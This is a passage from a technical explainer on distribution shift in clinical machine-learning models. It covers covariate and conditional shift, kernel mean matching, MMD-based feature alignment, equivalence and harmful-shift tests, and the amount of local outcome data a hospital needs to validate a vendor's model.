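A correlation between distance and loss cannot show that the difference in inputs caused the loss, because places whose inputs differ usually differ in other ways too. Correcting the inputs tests this more directly. If covariate shift caused the whole loss, making the source's patients resemble the target's should account for all of it. Any loss that remains unexplained must have another cause.

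Researchers can correct for the difference in inputs in two ways. They can keep the model and recalculate its error on source patients, giving more weight to those who are more common at the target, which measures how much of the loss the mix of patients explains. Or they can retrain the model on the weighted patients and test it at the target, which measures how much of the loss was avoidable. If the target's patients are harder to predict, reweighting the evaluation can explain the whole loss while retraining recovers none of it.

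### Kernel mean matching

Under covariate shift, the correct weight for a source patient is Q(X)/P(X), but estimating the two distributions is hard with more than a few inputs. *Kernel mean matching* avoids this step. Huang, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, proposed choosing the weights directly, so that the weighted source patients match the target patients as closely as possible in the kernel's function space. With weights β₁, …, β_m for the m source patients, the method minimises

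‖(1/m) Σᵢ βᵢ k(xᵢ, ·) − (1/n) Σⱼ k(zⱼ, ·)‖²

where k(xᵢ, ·) is the bump centred on source patient i. This is the squared MMD between the weighted source and the target. Each weight must lie between zero and a chosen maximum, and the weights must average about 1. Multiplying out gives, apart from a constant,

(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢβⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢ k(xᵢ, zⱼ)

The first term stops the weight from concentrating on source patients who resemble each other, and the second favours source patients who resemble many target patients. Standard software can solve this kind of problem without outcomes from the target.

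In the earlier worked example, the source patients had values 0 and 1 and the target patients had values 1 and 2. The best weights are 0 for the source patient at 0 and 2 for the one at 1, which lowers the squared distance (by the biased estimate) from 0.43 to 0.20. It cannot fall further because no source patient has a value near 2. The model's error on the source patient at 1 now also has to represent its error on the target patient at 2, and no choice of weights can show whether that is reasonable.

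Matching the inputs perfectly can still leave most of a change unexplained. In the invented example from the start, 20% of source patients and 25% of target patients had low blood pressure. Weights of 1.25 for patients with low pressure and 0.94 for the others reduce the MMD to zero and raise the source's mortality from 5.6% to 6.5%. Under covariate shift, the target's mortality was also 6.5%, so the correction explains the whole rise. Under label shift, it was 14.8%, so the correction explains only 0.9 points of a 9.2-point rise. Where better care had halved the risk at low pressure, the target's mortality was 4.0%, lower than the source's, so the correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

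### When retraining on weighted patients helps

Weighting changes a retrained model only if the model is too simple to fit all the patients at once. Suppose a severity score equals x², where x is a patient's standardised temperature, and a model predicts the score with a straight line. At a source where x follows N(0, 1), the best line is flat and has a mean squared error of 2. At a target where x follows N(1, 1), the same line has an error of 7. Refitting the line to source patients weighted to match the target gives 2x, and the error at the target falls to 2. A model that included x² would have fitted both sites perfectly without weighting. Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) likewise found, in *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching*, that the gains were largest and most consistent for models simpler than the data might suggest.

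Weighting also reduces precision, because a few patients end up with most of the weight. The *effective sample size*, (Σβᵢ)² / Σβᵢ², is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision. If one normally distributed input differs by one standard deviation between the sites, the correct weights reduce the effective sample size to 37% of the source sample. If 14 independent inputs each differ by half a standard deviation, it falls to 3%. The 1,631 stays that Singh and colleagues took from each hospital would then be equivalent to about 49 equally weighted stays, of which perhaps three ended in death. Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected.

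### Dividing a loss into three parts

Separating the effect of the mix of patients from that of conditional shift requires the source's expected loss r_P(x) for every kind of patient at the target, and the source has no information about kinds it never treated. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the problem by comparing the sites only where their patients overlap. They define a shared distribution S, with density proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is high only where both sites have many patients. The change in average loss is then the sum of three terms:

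1. E_S r_P − E_P r_P, the effect of moving from the source's patients to the shared ones, with the source's relation of outcome to inputs.
2. E_S [r_Q − r_P], the effect of changing that relation for the shared patients.
3. E_Q r_Q − E_S r_Q, the effect of moving from the shared patients to the target's, with the target's relation of outcome to inputs.

Suppose half of the source's patients are young and half are middle-aged, while half of the target's are middle-aged and half are old. At the source, the model is wrong for 5% of the young and 15% of the middle-aged, so its overall error is 10%. At the target, it is wrong for 20% of the middle-aged and 40% of the old, so its overall error is 30%. Only the middle-aged are shared, so the terms are 15 − 10 = 5 points for moving from the source's patients to the shared group, 20 − 15 = 5 points for the change in error within that group, and 30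 − 20 = 10 points for moving from the shared group to the target's patients.

In practice, the weights come from a classifier that predicts each patient's site. When the two samples are the same size, each source patient is weighted in proportion to the estimated probability of coming from the target, and each target patient in proportion to the estimated probability of coming from the source. Patients whom the classifier cannot confidently assign to either site therefore count most. The method needs outcomes from the target, but fewer than training a new model there would require.

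The remedy depends on which term is large. If the first is large, reweighting the existing data may be enough. If the second is large, the model needs new inputs or new outcome data, and if the third is large, it needs data on the kinds of patient that were rare at the source. But the third term also includes any conditional shift among those patients. The old patients in the example may have a high error because the training data included none like them or because the target site treats them differently, and the calculation attributes the error to the difference in inputs in both cases.

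Cai and colleagues checked the method on census data by creating shifts whose cause they knew. They trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who has a job, without education as an input. Its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the loss to conditional shift, and retraining with education included raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, people aged 25 or under were overrepresented in the training data. The method attributed the loss to the difference in inputs, and retraining on reweighted data raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the method attributed most of the loss to the third term. There were no older people in the data to reweight, so the researchers collected data from all ages, and accuracy rose from 66% to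 73%.

The three terms are averages, so a small total can hide a large loss in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides the loss in a similar way, then searches for subgroups in which either kind of shift has caused a large loss. Before the search, a domain expert sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum loss worth reporting.

### Moves between American states

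*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this division to real moves, mostly between American states, using census and traffic data. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 moves, and conditional shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of these, according to the detailed results (the introduction gives 80%). The table shows seven moves the researchers chose to cover different kinds of shift. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy at the source predicted its accuracy at the target, across thousands of models.

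| Move | Outcome | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² of source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income over $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Recent change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
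| California to Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older Californians | Income over $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In all five moves between places, models lost accuracy mainly because of conditional shift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The difference in inputs caused most of the loss only in the move through time and in the last move, which the researchers constructed by changing the proportions of young and old people. Source accuracy also predicted target accuracy better in those two cases.

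Conditional shift can come from a missing variable, as the income model's move to Puerto Rico shows. The model's predictions differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. Liu and colleagues suspected that language mattered, since Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, and adding a variable for English proficiency cut the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference for a move from California to South Dakota.

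Adding that variable would probably have increased the MMD between California and Puerto Rico, because English proficiency differs so much between them, while the loss fell. Whether a difference between places counts as covariate or conditional shift depends on which variables the data include. A hospital that records only a few inputs may find a small MMD because it has not recorded the variables that differ.

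That is also the usual explanation for why these results differ from those on photographs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 moves in three census datasets, attributes conditional shift in such data to missing variables and hidden confounders.

The income data have only nine inputs, and none of the five datasets is medical, so the proportions may not carry over to hospitals. Counting only moves with large losses may also overstate the role of conditional shift in an ordinary move. Conditional shift was still the most common kind in a larger version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in August 2025), which covers 172 pairs from eight datasets. Training methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

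### Matching features during training

Instead of weighting patients, developers can train a network to produce features that look alike at both sites. The bound that links MMD to a model's error motivates this approach. The network minimises

prediction loss at the source + λ × MMD²(φ(X), φ(Z))

where φ is the network's own representation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each training step the developers pass a batch of source patients and a batch of target patients through the network. The prediction loss uses only the source patients' outcomes, while the penalty uses the features of both groups.

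Ouyang and Key (2021) report some of the best results for this method in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Generalization in the Presence of Distribution and Missingness*. They also trained a second network to hide some of the source's values, so that the pattern of missing data matched the target's. This stops a model from relying on inputs that the target rarely records, such as a laboratory test that its doctors seldom order. The table shows average performance at the target over ten runs. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the last.

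| Method | Synthetic data (squared error) | Bicycle hire (root mean squared error) | Fraud detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.7 | 116.2 | 0.863 |
| Kernel mean matching | 17.7 | 116.5 | Not reported |
| MMD penalty on features | 2.3 | 107.7 | 0.864 |
| Matching missing values | 2.6 | 106.1 | 0.873 |
| Both | 0.33 | 98.7 | 0.872 |

The gains depend heavily on the data. On the fraud data, the penalty on features raised the AUC by 0.0015, well within the variation between runs, and nearly all the improvement came from matching the missing values. On the bicycle data, the combined method reduced the error by 15%. Kernel mean matching helped on neither of the datasets with reported results. These results are for the target only, so we cannot tell from them what share of the original loss the methods recovered.

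The large improvement on synthetic data depended on the kind of shift Ouyang and Key created. They lowered one input by about 1 over half of its range and left the outcomes unchanged, so a recorded value of 2 implied a different outcome at the target. They call this covariate shift, but it is a conditional shift in the sense used here. The penalty worked because the input whose distribution had changed was also the one that had become misleading, and another input could replace it. The same would be true of a hospital whose laboratory reads creatinine too low. The penalty would not help at a hospital that treats the same patients better, because the inputs would already match.

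### Benchmarks of feature matching

Larger comparisons have been less favourable. On DomainBed, a suite for comparing training methods on images, carefully tuned standard training did about as well as the specialised methods. Cai and colleagues cite a similar result by Sagawa and colleagues, who found no meaningful gain in robustness over standard training on WILDS, a collection of real shifts across hospitals, regions and other settings.

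To find out why, Cai and colleagues applied their decomposition to satellite images from WILDS. They compared standard training with DANN, a method that trains features so that a classifier cannot tell which site they came from. DANN has the same aim as an MMD penalty but uses a classifier instead of a kernel. It reduced the loss due to differences in features, but the loss due to a changed relation between features and labels grew, and accuracy at the target was no better than with standard training. In making the sites look alike, DANN had apparently given the same features to images that needed different labels.

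*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) includes a more recent comparison with an MMD penalty, which matches several training environments to each other because the network has no access to the test images. On the easy version of Spawrious, a set of artificial pictures of dogs against changing backgrounds, the penalty raised average accuracy from 91.0% to 93.1%. On the hard version, accuracy was 76.6% with the penalty and 77.4% with standard training, a difference that could easily be chance because each method was run only three times.

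The penalty appears to do far better on two other collections, but sampling could explain much of the improvement. Accuracy rose from 33.0% to 65.4% on coloured digits and from 62.9% to 90.8% on Waterbirds, which shows water birds and land birds against matching or mismatched backgrounds. However, standard training drew images at random, while the MMD runs drew equally from each environment. In the researchers' preliminary tests of their own method, changing only the sampling often made a large difference. With one version, accuracy on the worst group of coloured digits went from 8.5% under random sampling to 64.1% when every group was equally common. The comparison is inexact because those tests balanced groups, not environments.

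On the hard version of Spawrious, a smaller distance did not always bring better accuracy. Medina and colleagues measured the MMD between the environments in each network's features. It was 19.12 with standard training and 3.60 with DANN, but DANN's accuracy of 76.8% was no higher than that of standard training. Their own method, which discourages a network from using the parts of an image that identify the background, had an MMD of 2.79 and an accuracy of 82.2%, though it needed labels for the backgrounds. Since DANN removed four-fifths of the distance without improving accuracy, the new method's gain probably came from ignoring the background rather than from the smaller distance.

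### Different outcome rates

Matching features between sites can do harm when outcomes occur at different rates. Suppose 10% of patients at the source and 50% at the target have a disease. If the features match perfectly, any classifier using them flags the same share of patients at both sites. A classifier that makes no errors at the source flags 10%, so missed cases make up at least 40% of all patients at the target. Flagging more patients would lower the minimum error at the target but raise it at the source by the same amount.

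*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a more general version, in which the features need not match perfectly:

error at source + error at target ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_φ)²

Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the sites' outcome frequencies, and d_φ is the same distance between their features. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The limit applies when d_Y is larger than d_φ. Reducing d_φ then raises the minimum total error, and if the network also keeps its error low at the source, the increase must occur at the target.

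The formula gives a weak lower bound in many cases. For frequencies of 10% and 50% and perfectly matched features, it gives a minimum total error of about 7 percentage points, whereas the simple argument above gives 40. In intensive care the minimum would be lower still. With mortality of 3.9% and 9.3%, the simple argument gives a minimum of 5.4 points, and a classifier that never predicts death has a total error of 13.2 points.

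Equal outcome rates are no guarantee either. The same paper gives an example in which both distances are zero and the errors at the two sites add up to 100%. Suppose source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. A classifier on the raw inputs could avoid all errors by labelling everything between −½ and 1½ positive. If a network instead shifts the two ranges so they coincide, the features match perfectly, but every positive point from one site lands on a negative point from the other. Any classifier using those features must then misclassify one point in each such pair.

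*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls the usual approach "fundamentally flawed" when outcome rates differ, and proposes matching the features of patients with the same outcome. This is difficult without outcomes from the target, because the method has to infer them. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that forcing features to match also discards information, which can make even the best classifier on those features worse. In practice, nobody can guarantee that the better match will make up for this.

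The hospital with the vendor's offer should therefore ask how the vendor trained the network's features before taking a small MMD in those features as a good sign.

### What covariate shift can predict about conditional shift

Experiments in social science provide the best argument for measuring inputs even when correcting them leaves most of a loss in place. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments, such as tests of how the wording of a choice affects decisions. Together the projects contributed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. They treated each site in turn as a source and tried to predict the result at a second site, using only the second site's covariates, such as age, sex, education and political views.

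Reweighting did not work well in tests by Jin and colleagues. They calculated intervals that should have contained the target's result 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored all differences between sites contained it less often than that. Intervals that adjusted for covariates also fell short, and sometimes did even worse. Adjusted estimates were not consistently closer to the truth. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments by Lu and colleagues, in which covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

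They then compared the strength of the two kinds of shift. Their measure of covariate shift takes the difference in each covariate's mean, divides it by the standard deviation at the source, and averages over the L covariates:

covariate shift = √[(1/L) Σ (difference in mean / standard deviation)²]

Their measure of conditional shift is the average difference between results at the target and what the source would predict for people with the same covariates, divided by the standard deviation of such differences at the source. On these scales, conditional shift was smaller than covariate shift in most pairs of sites, and it tended to be larger where covariate shift was larger. For example, pairs that included a site outside the United States tended to have more of both.

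The size of the covariate shift is a fair indication of the size of the conditional shift, even though the covariates explain little of the change in the outcome. Both can be true because the effect of a shift depends on its strength and on how much the outcome varies with whatever has shifted. Suppose covariates explain 10% of the variance in an outcome. The unexplained part then has three times the standard deviation of the explained part, so if both shift by the same number of standard deviations, conditional shift moves the average outcome three times as far.

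Jin and colleagues used this to build wider intervals, assuming that conditional shift is no stronger than covariate shift. These intervals reached the intended 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Intervals based on the worst possible conditional shift also reached that coverage but were much wider.

The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random influences alter the population at each site. Because these influences are not concentrated on any particular variable, they change recorded and unrecorded characteristics to a similar degree. The explanation suits laboratories trying to follow the same protocol. Jin and colleagues warn that it may fail if sites recruit differently, for instance if one uses students and another only middle-aged people. Hospitals have many such deliberate differences, including referral patterns, specialist units and treatment policies.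 English proficiency in Puerto Rico was also one large difference, not the sum of many small ones.

Sample size may also account for part of the relation. Both measures include sampling error, so a site with few participants tends to appear further away on both. This effect would largely disappear in comparisons between hospitals with thousands of stays.

This covariate shift measure is closely related to MMD. For small differences in the means of many independent, standardised inputs, MMD with the median heuristic bandwidth is a little over half of the measure. When the researchers used measures without their standardisation, the relation no longer held or gave much wider intervals.

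If the same rule held in intensive care, a hospital could calculate a range for its mortality before collecting any outcomes. Suppose its 14 inputs differ from the source's by an average of 0.2 standard deviations on this measure, which corresponds to an MMD of about 0.11. Suppose also that reweighting the source's data to match the hospital's patients gives a mortality of 6%, and that the inputs explain a tenth of the variation in who dies. Conditional shift could then move mortality by up to about 4.5 percentage points, to between 1.5% and 10.5%. If the inputs differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, the range would be 4.9% to 7.1%. Nobody appears to have tested this rule on hospitals, but eICU records both inputs and deaths at 179 eligible hospitals, so researchers could use it to compare the two kinds of shift directly.

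## What can a site measure besides the discrepancy before it deploys a model?

Until someone tests that rule on hospitals, a hospital that has to answer a vendor needs evidence it can collect now. Some methods need only patients' inputs, while others need a table of summary statistics, the vendor's training data or patient outcomes at the hospital.

### Testing for similarity instead of difference

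An ordinary MMD test assumes that two sites are identical until the data show otherwise, so small hospitals tend to pass for lack of data and large ones fail over trivial differences. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, developed one for MMD with the hypotheses

H₀: MMD(P, Q) ≥ θ  against  H₁: MMD(P, Q) < θ

where θ is the *margin*, the distance below which the hospital would treat the sites as practically the same. Rejecting this null hypothesis is evidence of similarity, and the 5% level limits how often the test wrongly declares two sites similar. The procedure has four steps:

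1. Calculate the MMD between the source and target samples, using the biased estimate.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the source patients, with replacement, and calculate its MMD from the original source sample. Do the same for the target patients, and add the two distances.
3. Repeat step 2 many times and find the value that 95% of the sums stay below. This is the allowance for sampling error.
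4. Declare the sites equivalent if the MMD from step 1 plus the allowance is less than θ.

The allowance works because MMD satisfies the triangle inequality. The true distance between two sites is at most the distance between their samples plus the distances from each sample to its own site's distribution.

Liu and Gandy compared this resampling procedure with an older one based on a normal approximation. In one experiment, one sample contained handwritten 1s and the other a mixture of 1s and 3s. The older procedure declared equivalence too often when the distance was at or above the margin. The resampling procedure controlled its error rate, and it nearly always declared equivalence when both samples contained only 1s.

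Choosing the margin θ is harder than running the test. Liu and Gandy suggest a margin just large enough to give the test a chosen power, such as 80%, when the sites are identical. That margin is larger when there are fewer patients, so hospitals with less data get a more lenient test. With one normally distributed input, a bandwidth of 1 and 100 patients at each site, the margin would be about 0.34. If the input is age, with a standard deviation of 17 years, two hospitals at that distance have mean ages about 13 years apart. With 5,000 patients at each site, the margin would be about 0.05, which corresponds to a difference in mean age of slightly less than two years.

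A margin based on performance would avoid this problem. The hospital could derive one from the earlier bound, which limits the change in average loss under covariate shift to ‖r‖ × MMD. If the norm ‖r‖ were 0.5 and the hospital could accept a change in average loss of 0.05, θ would be 0.1. The hospital would then need about 1,100 patients at each site to be reasonably sure of passing, even if the sites were identical. But hospitals rarely know the norm. Liu and Gandy describe what the margin means in practice as an open problem, and contrast it with drug trials, where explicit biological criteria often define equivalence.

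Even with a well-chosen margin, the test cannot rule out conditional shift.

### Tests aimed at harmful shifts

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces the Detectron, a test meant to detect only the differences that threaten a model's predictions. It checks whether other models could fit the source data equally well and still disagree with the deployed model about the target's patients. If they can, the source data do not determine the right predictions for those patients.

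The test trains a new classifier of the same type as the deployed model, rewarding it for classifying source patients correctly and for disagreeing with the deployed model on N target patients. Each disagreement has a weight of 1/(N + 1), so disagreeing on every target patient counts less than classifying one more source patient correctly. The test then sets aside the target patients on whom the two disagree and trains another classifier on the rest, up to five classifiers in all. The test statistic is the share of target patients on whom any of the classifiers disagreed with the model. To find out how much disagreement to expect by chance, the researchers repeat the procedure 100 times with N held-out source patients in place of the target patients.

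A variant of the test compares how uncertain the combined classifiers are about each patient, and it was usually more powerful than the original. The table shows the variant's power at the 5% significance level on heart-disease records from several countries and on tissue images from different hospitals.

| Test | Heart disease, 10 patients | Heart disease, 50 | Tissue, 10 images | Tissue, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
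| Detectron (uncertainty) | 45% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 9% | 27% | 42% | 69% |
| Source–target classifier | 15% | 98% | 11% | 59% |
| Separate tests on model outputs | 13% | 46% | 16% | 87% |

The results are impressive for such small samples. However, every shift tested lowered the models' performance, so the results do not show whether the Detectron also flags harmless shifts.

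The Detectron probably sometimes raises an alarm over a shift that leaves the model's error unchanged. In the earlier example of a model that ignores X₂, raising the mean of X₂ by three standard deviations had no effect on the error. But a new decision tree could reverse the prediction for anyone whose X₂ is higher than that of every source patient. No source patient's prediction would change, but with 5,000 source patients, the reversal would apply to about a quarter of target patients. The Detectron would count those patients as disagreements and could raise an alarm. Ginsberg and colleagues define a harmful shift as one that "may weaken" a model's performance, and they warn that the test's sensitivity could keep models out of places where they would be useful.

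The Detectron also assumes that P(Y | X) is the same at both sites, so it cannot detect conditional shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* lists this assumption among the unsolved difficulties of testing for covariate shift.

Later researchers have adopted the test. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) favours it because it needs little tuning and does best with fewer than 100 samples, though this assessment appears to rest on the original results. The test requires the source's labelled data and up to 505 rounds of training, so the vendor would have to run it on inputs the hospital supplied. The training takes little compute for a model of hospital records but could take a lot for a large image network.

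### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Several methods estimate accuracy from a model's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to the outcome it predicts. Guillory and colleagues used the difference of confidences, and Garg and colleagues proposed the best-known method, *average thresholded confidence*.

The method picks a confidence threshold so that, among held-out source patients, the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right for 85% of these patients and 85% of its predictions for them have a confidence above 0.70, the threshold is 0.70. If 78% of its predictions at the target are above 0.70, its estimated accuracy there is 78%.

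A single confidence threshold works poorly when one outcome is much rarer than the other, because models tend to be overconfident about common outcomes and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each predicted class. They tested this on 197 shifts, of which 190 were artificial corruptions of small photographs and seven were moves from one collection of skin-lesion images to collections from other institutions. The average error in estimated accuracy fell from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points. When they first rescaled the model's confidence, the error fell from 4.5 to 2.9 points.

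Class-specific methods can also estimate the AUC, with an average error of 0.060, compared with 0.092 for the ordinary versions. An error of 0.060 is still larger than the average loss of 0.037 in the review by Rockenschaub and colleagues. The error might be smaller for a change of hospital, since many of the artificial corruptions were probably more severe, but a hospital could not rely on such an estimate to detect a typical loss.

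Changes in outcome frequency caused much larger errors. When the test images came only from the two rarest classes, the accuracy estimates were off by 27.0 points with the ordinary methods and 21.7 with the class-specific ones.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that these methods rely only on evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions may be biased after a shift. It adds a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, as a second source of evidence. This could help with unfamiliar images, but the second model also uses only the inputs.

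In the blood-pressure example from the beginning, 25% of patients at the target site have low blood pressure. The model is 80% confident that each of them will survive and 98% confident that each of the others will, so its average confidence is 93.5%. Its actual accuracy is also 93.5% under covariate shift, but it is 85.2% under label shift and 96.0% if better care has halved the risk for patients with low blood pressure. Thresholds cannot distinguish these cases, because the inputs and the model's confidence are the same in all three.

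### Reweighting with summary statistics

A hospital may know some of its outcomes but be unable to share patient records. *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023) uses the summary statistics found in the first table of most medical papers, such as how common each condition is among patients with and without the outcome. The method reweights the source patients until their statistics match the hospital's, then calculates the model's AUC and Brier score on the reweighted patients. It resembles kernel mean matching but needs no individual records from the hospital.

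Because the table separates patients by outcome, it contains information about P(Y | X) as well as P(X). In the blood-pressure example, the hospital would need to share only three numbers: overall mortality, the share of patients with low pressure among those who died, and the same share among those who survived. Under covariate shift, mortality would be 6.5% and 77% of those who died would have had low pressure. With better care, the figures would be 4.0% and 63%. The method can therefore correct for a conditional shift that appears in the table, but not for one that depends on details the table omits. It also requires every kind of patient at the target to be present at the source.

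El-Hay and colleagues tested the method on five American databases, each with between 206,000 and 3.3 million patients treated for depression. They trained models to predict five outcomes, such as seizures and fractures, within a year of diagnosis. For most models that used age, sex and 84 features of medical history, the method's estimate of the external AUC was closer to the true value than the AUC measured on the source data was. For models that used only age and sex, the estimate was sometimes further away. The method gave no estimate for some pairs of databases because their patients' characteristics overlapped too little. In one database, 97.2% of patients were 65 or older, compared with 0.7% in another.

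The estimated Brier scores were very accurate for both kinds of model, but this is probably easier to achieve than it sounds, because the outcomes are rare. In the largest insurance database, 0.4% of patients had a seizure. A model that gave every patient a 0.4% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.004, so the score depends almost entirely on how common the outcome is and very little on which patients the model ranks highest.

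A hospital with few recorded deaths cannot produce a precise table, so the method reduces the data the hospital has to share more than the data it has to collect. It is most useful for comparing several vendors' models, since each vendor can run the calculation from the same table.

### Estimating external performance from source data alone

A vendor can learn something about transfer without any data from the hospital. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that medical models often rely on *shortcuts*, which are features of how a hospital records its data that happen to correlate with a diagnosis, such as the contrast setting on a scanner used mainly for very ill patients.

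To measure the shortcuts, the researchers randomly rearrange the pixels within each source image. The anatomy disappears, but the number of dark and bright pixels stays the same. They then train a second model on the scrambled images. If this model does better than guessing, they attribute the excess to shortcuts and subtract it:

estimated external AUC = source AUC − scrambled AUC + 0.5

They applied the same idea to heart tracings, sound recordings and text. The table shows six of the eleven comparisons.

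| Data | Source AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston to Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford to Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 on chest X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung disease on CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
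| Readmission, from discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, the source AUC was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. Some estimates were too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled in that average. The average absolute error of the estimates was about 0.05. For the model trained at Stanford, the uncorrected source AUC was closer to the true AUC than the estimate was.

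The formula assumes that everything the scrambled model learned fails at other hospitals and that everything else transfers. For heart tracings, the first assumption was clearly wrong, perhaps because some heart conditions change the overall distribution of voltages. The method also misses shortcuts that depend on shape or position, and it doesn't account for differences in treatment between hospitals.

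The formula uses no target data, so the estimate describes only the model and is the same for every target hospital. For that reason, it can detect a danger that MMD misses. In the earlier example of portable X-ray machines, the distance between two hospitals' images could be close to zero, yet training a model on scrambled images from the source hospital might well show that the look of a portable X-ray predicts disease there.

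Ong Ly and colleagues designed the method for images, signals and text, so it does not directly suit a mortality model with a few dozen tabular inputs.

### The cost of local outcomes

Local outcomes measure performance directly, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The drawback is that an AUC from a small sample is imprecise. A formula by Hanley and McNeil gives its standard error when there are d deaths and s survivors and the AUC is A:

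SE² = [A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (s − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (d × s)

With 500 patients and 10% mortality, there are 50 deaths (d) and 450 survivors (s). For an AUC of 0.80, the standard error is then 0.0385, so the 95% interval extends about 0.075 either side of the estimate.

| Patients with known outcomes | 95% interval at 10% mortality | 95% interval at 6% mortality |
|---|---|---|
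| 200 | ± 0.120 | ± 0.153 |
| 500 | ± 0.075 | ± 0.097 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.053 | ± 0.068 |
| 2,000 | ± 0.038 | ± 0.048 |
| 5,000 | ± 0.024 | ± 0.031 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many patients. With 500 patients, a hospital could detect a collapse in performance, but not a loss of 0.037. An interval narrow enough to detect that loss would take about 2,100 patients at 10% mortality.

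The work needed to test a model at a site depends on the outcome it predicts. Death in hospital is already in the records, so a unit with 1,000 stays a year can test the model on its past patients if it has stored the inputs. But a radiologist has to confirm a finding on an X-ray. At five minutes per image, 500 images would take 42 hours and 5,000 would take 417.

A site needs far fewer patients to detect large errors in the predicted probabilities than to estimate AUC precisely. In the blood-pressure example under label shift, the model would predict 13 deaths among 200 patients, but about 30 would occur. If the predictions were right, more than 20 deaths would be rare. A hospital could therefore discover with 200 patients that the model understates risk, although the interval around an AUC estimated from the same patients would extend more than 0.1 on either side.

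The hospital can check outcomes as they arrive instead of waiting for a fixed number. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes tests that follow a model's errors and raise an alarm only when its risk of misclassification has risen by more than a tolerated amount, such as 10%. In a simulation where a linear classifier no longer fitted the target's patients, the test needed only a small number of them to raise an alarm. Harmless differences in inputs do not trigger such a test, because it measures errors.

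### Thresholds and fine-tuning in four hospital groups

Local outcomes can also help improve a model, sometimes with only a small change. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, studied neural networks that used blood tests and vital signs to identify COVID-19 in patients arriving at emergency departments. They trained a network at each of four hospital groups (trusts) in England and tested it at the other three in three ways: as supplied, with a new alarm threshold chosen on local patients, and after *fine-tuning* (further training on local data). They set every threshold to aim for a sensitivity of 85%. The table gives averages at each receiving trust.

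| Receiving trust | AUC as supplied | AUC after fine-tuning | Sensitivity as supplied | Sensitivity with new threshold | Sensitivity after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 75.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 67.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 71.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

The AUC barely reflected the main problem. At Portsmouth, the imported models' average AUC was only 0.033 below that of a model trained there, but they missed about a third of COVID-19 cases instead of the intended 15%. Changing the threshold corrected most of this shortfall in sensitivity. Raising sensitivity this way leaves the AUC unchanged but causes more false alarms.

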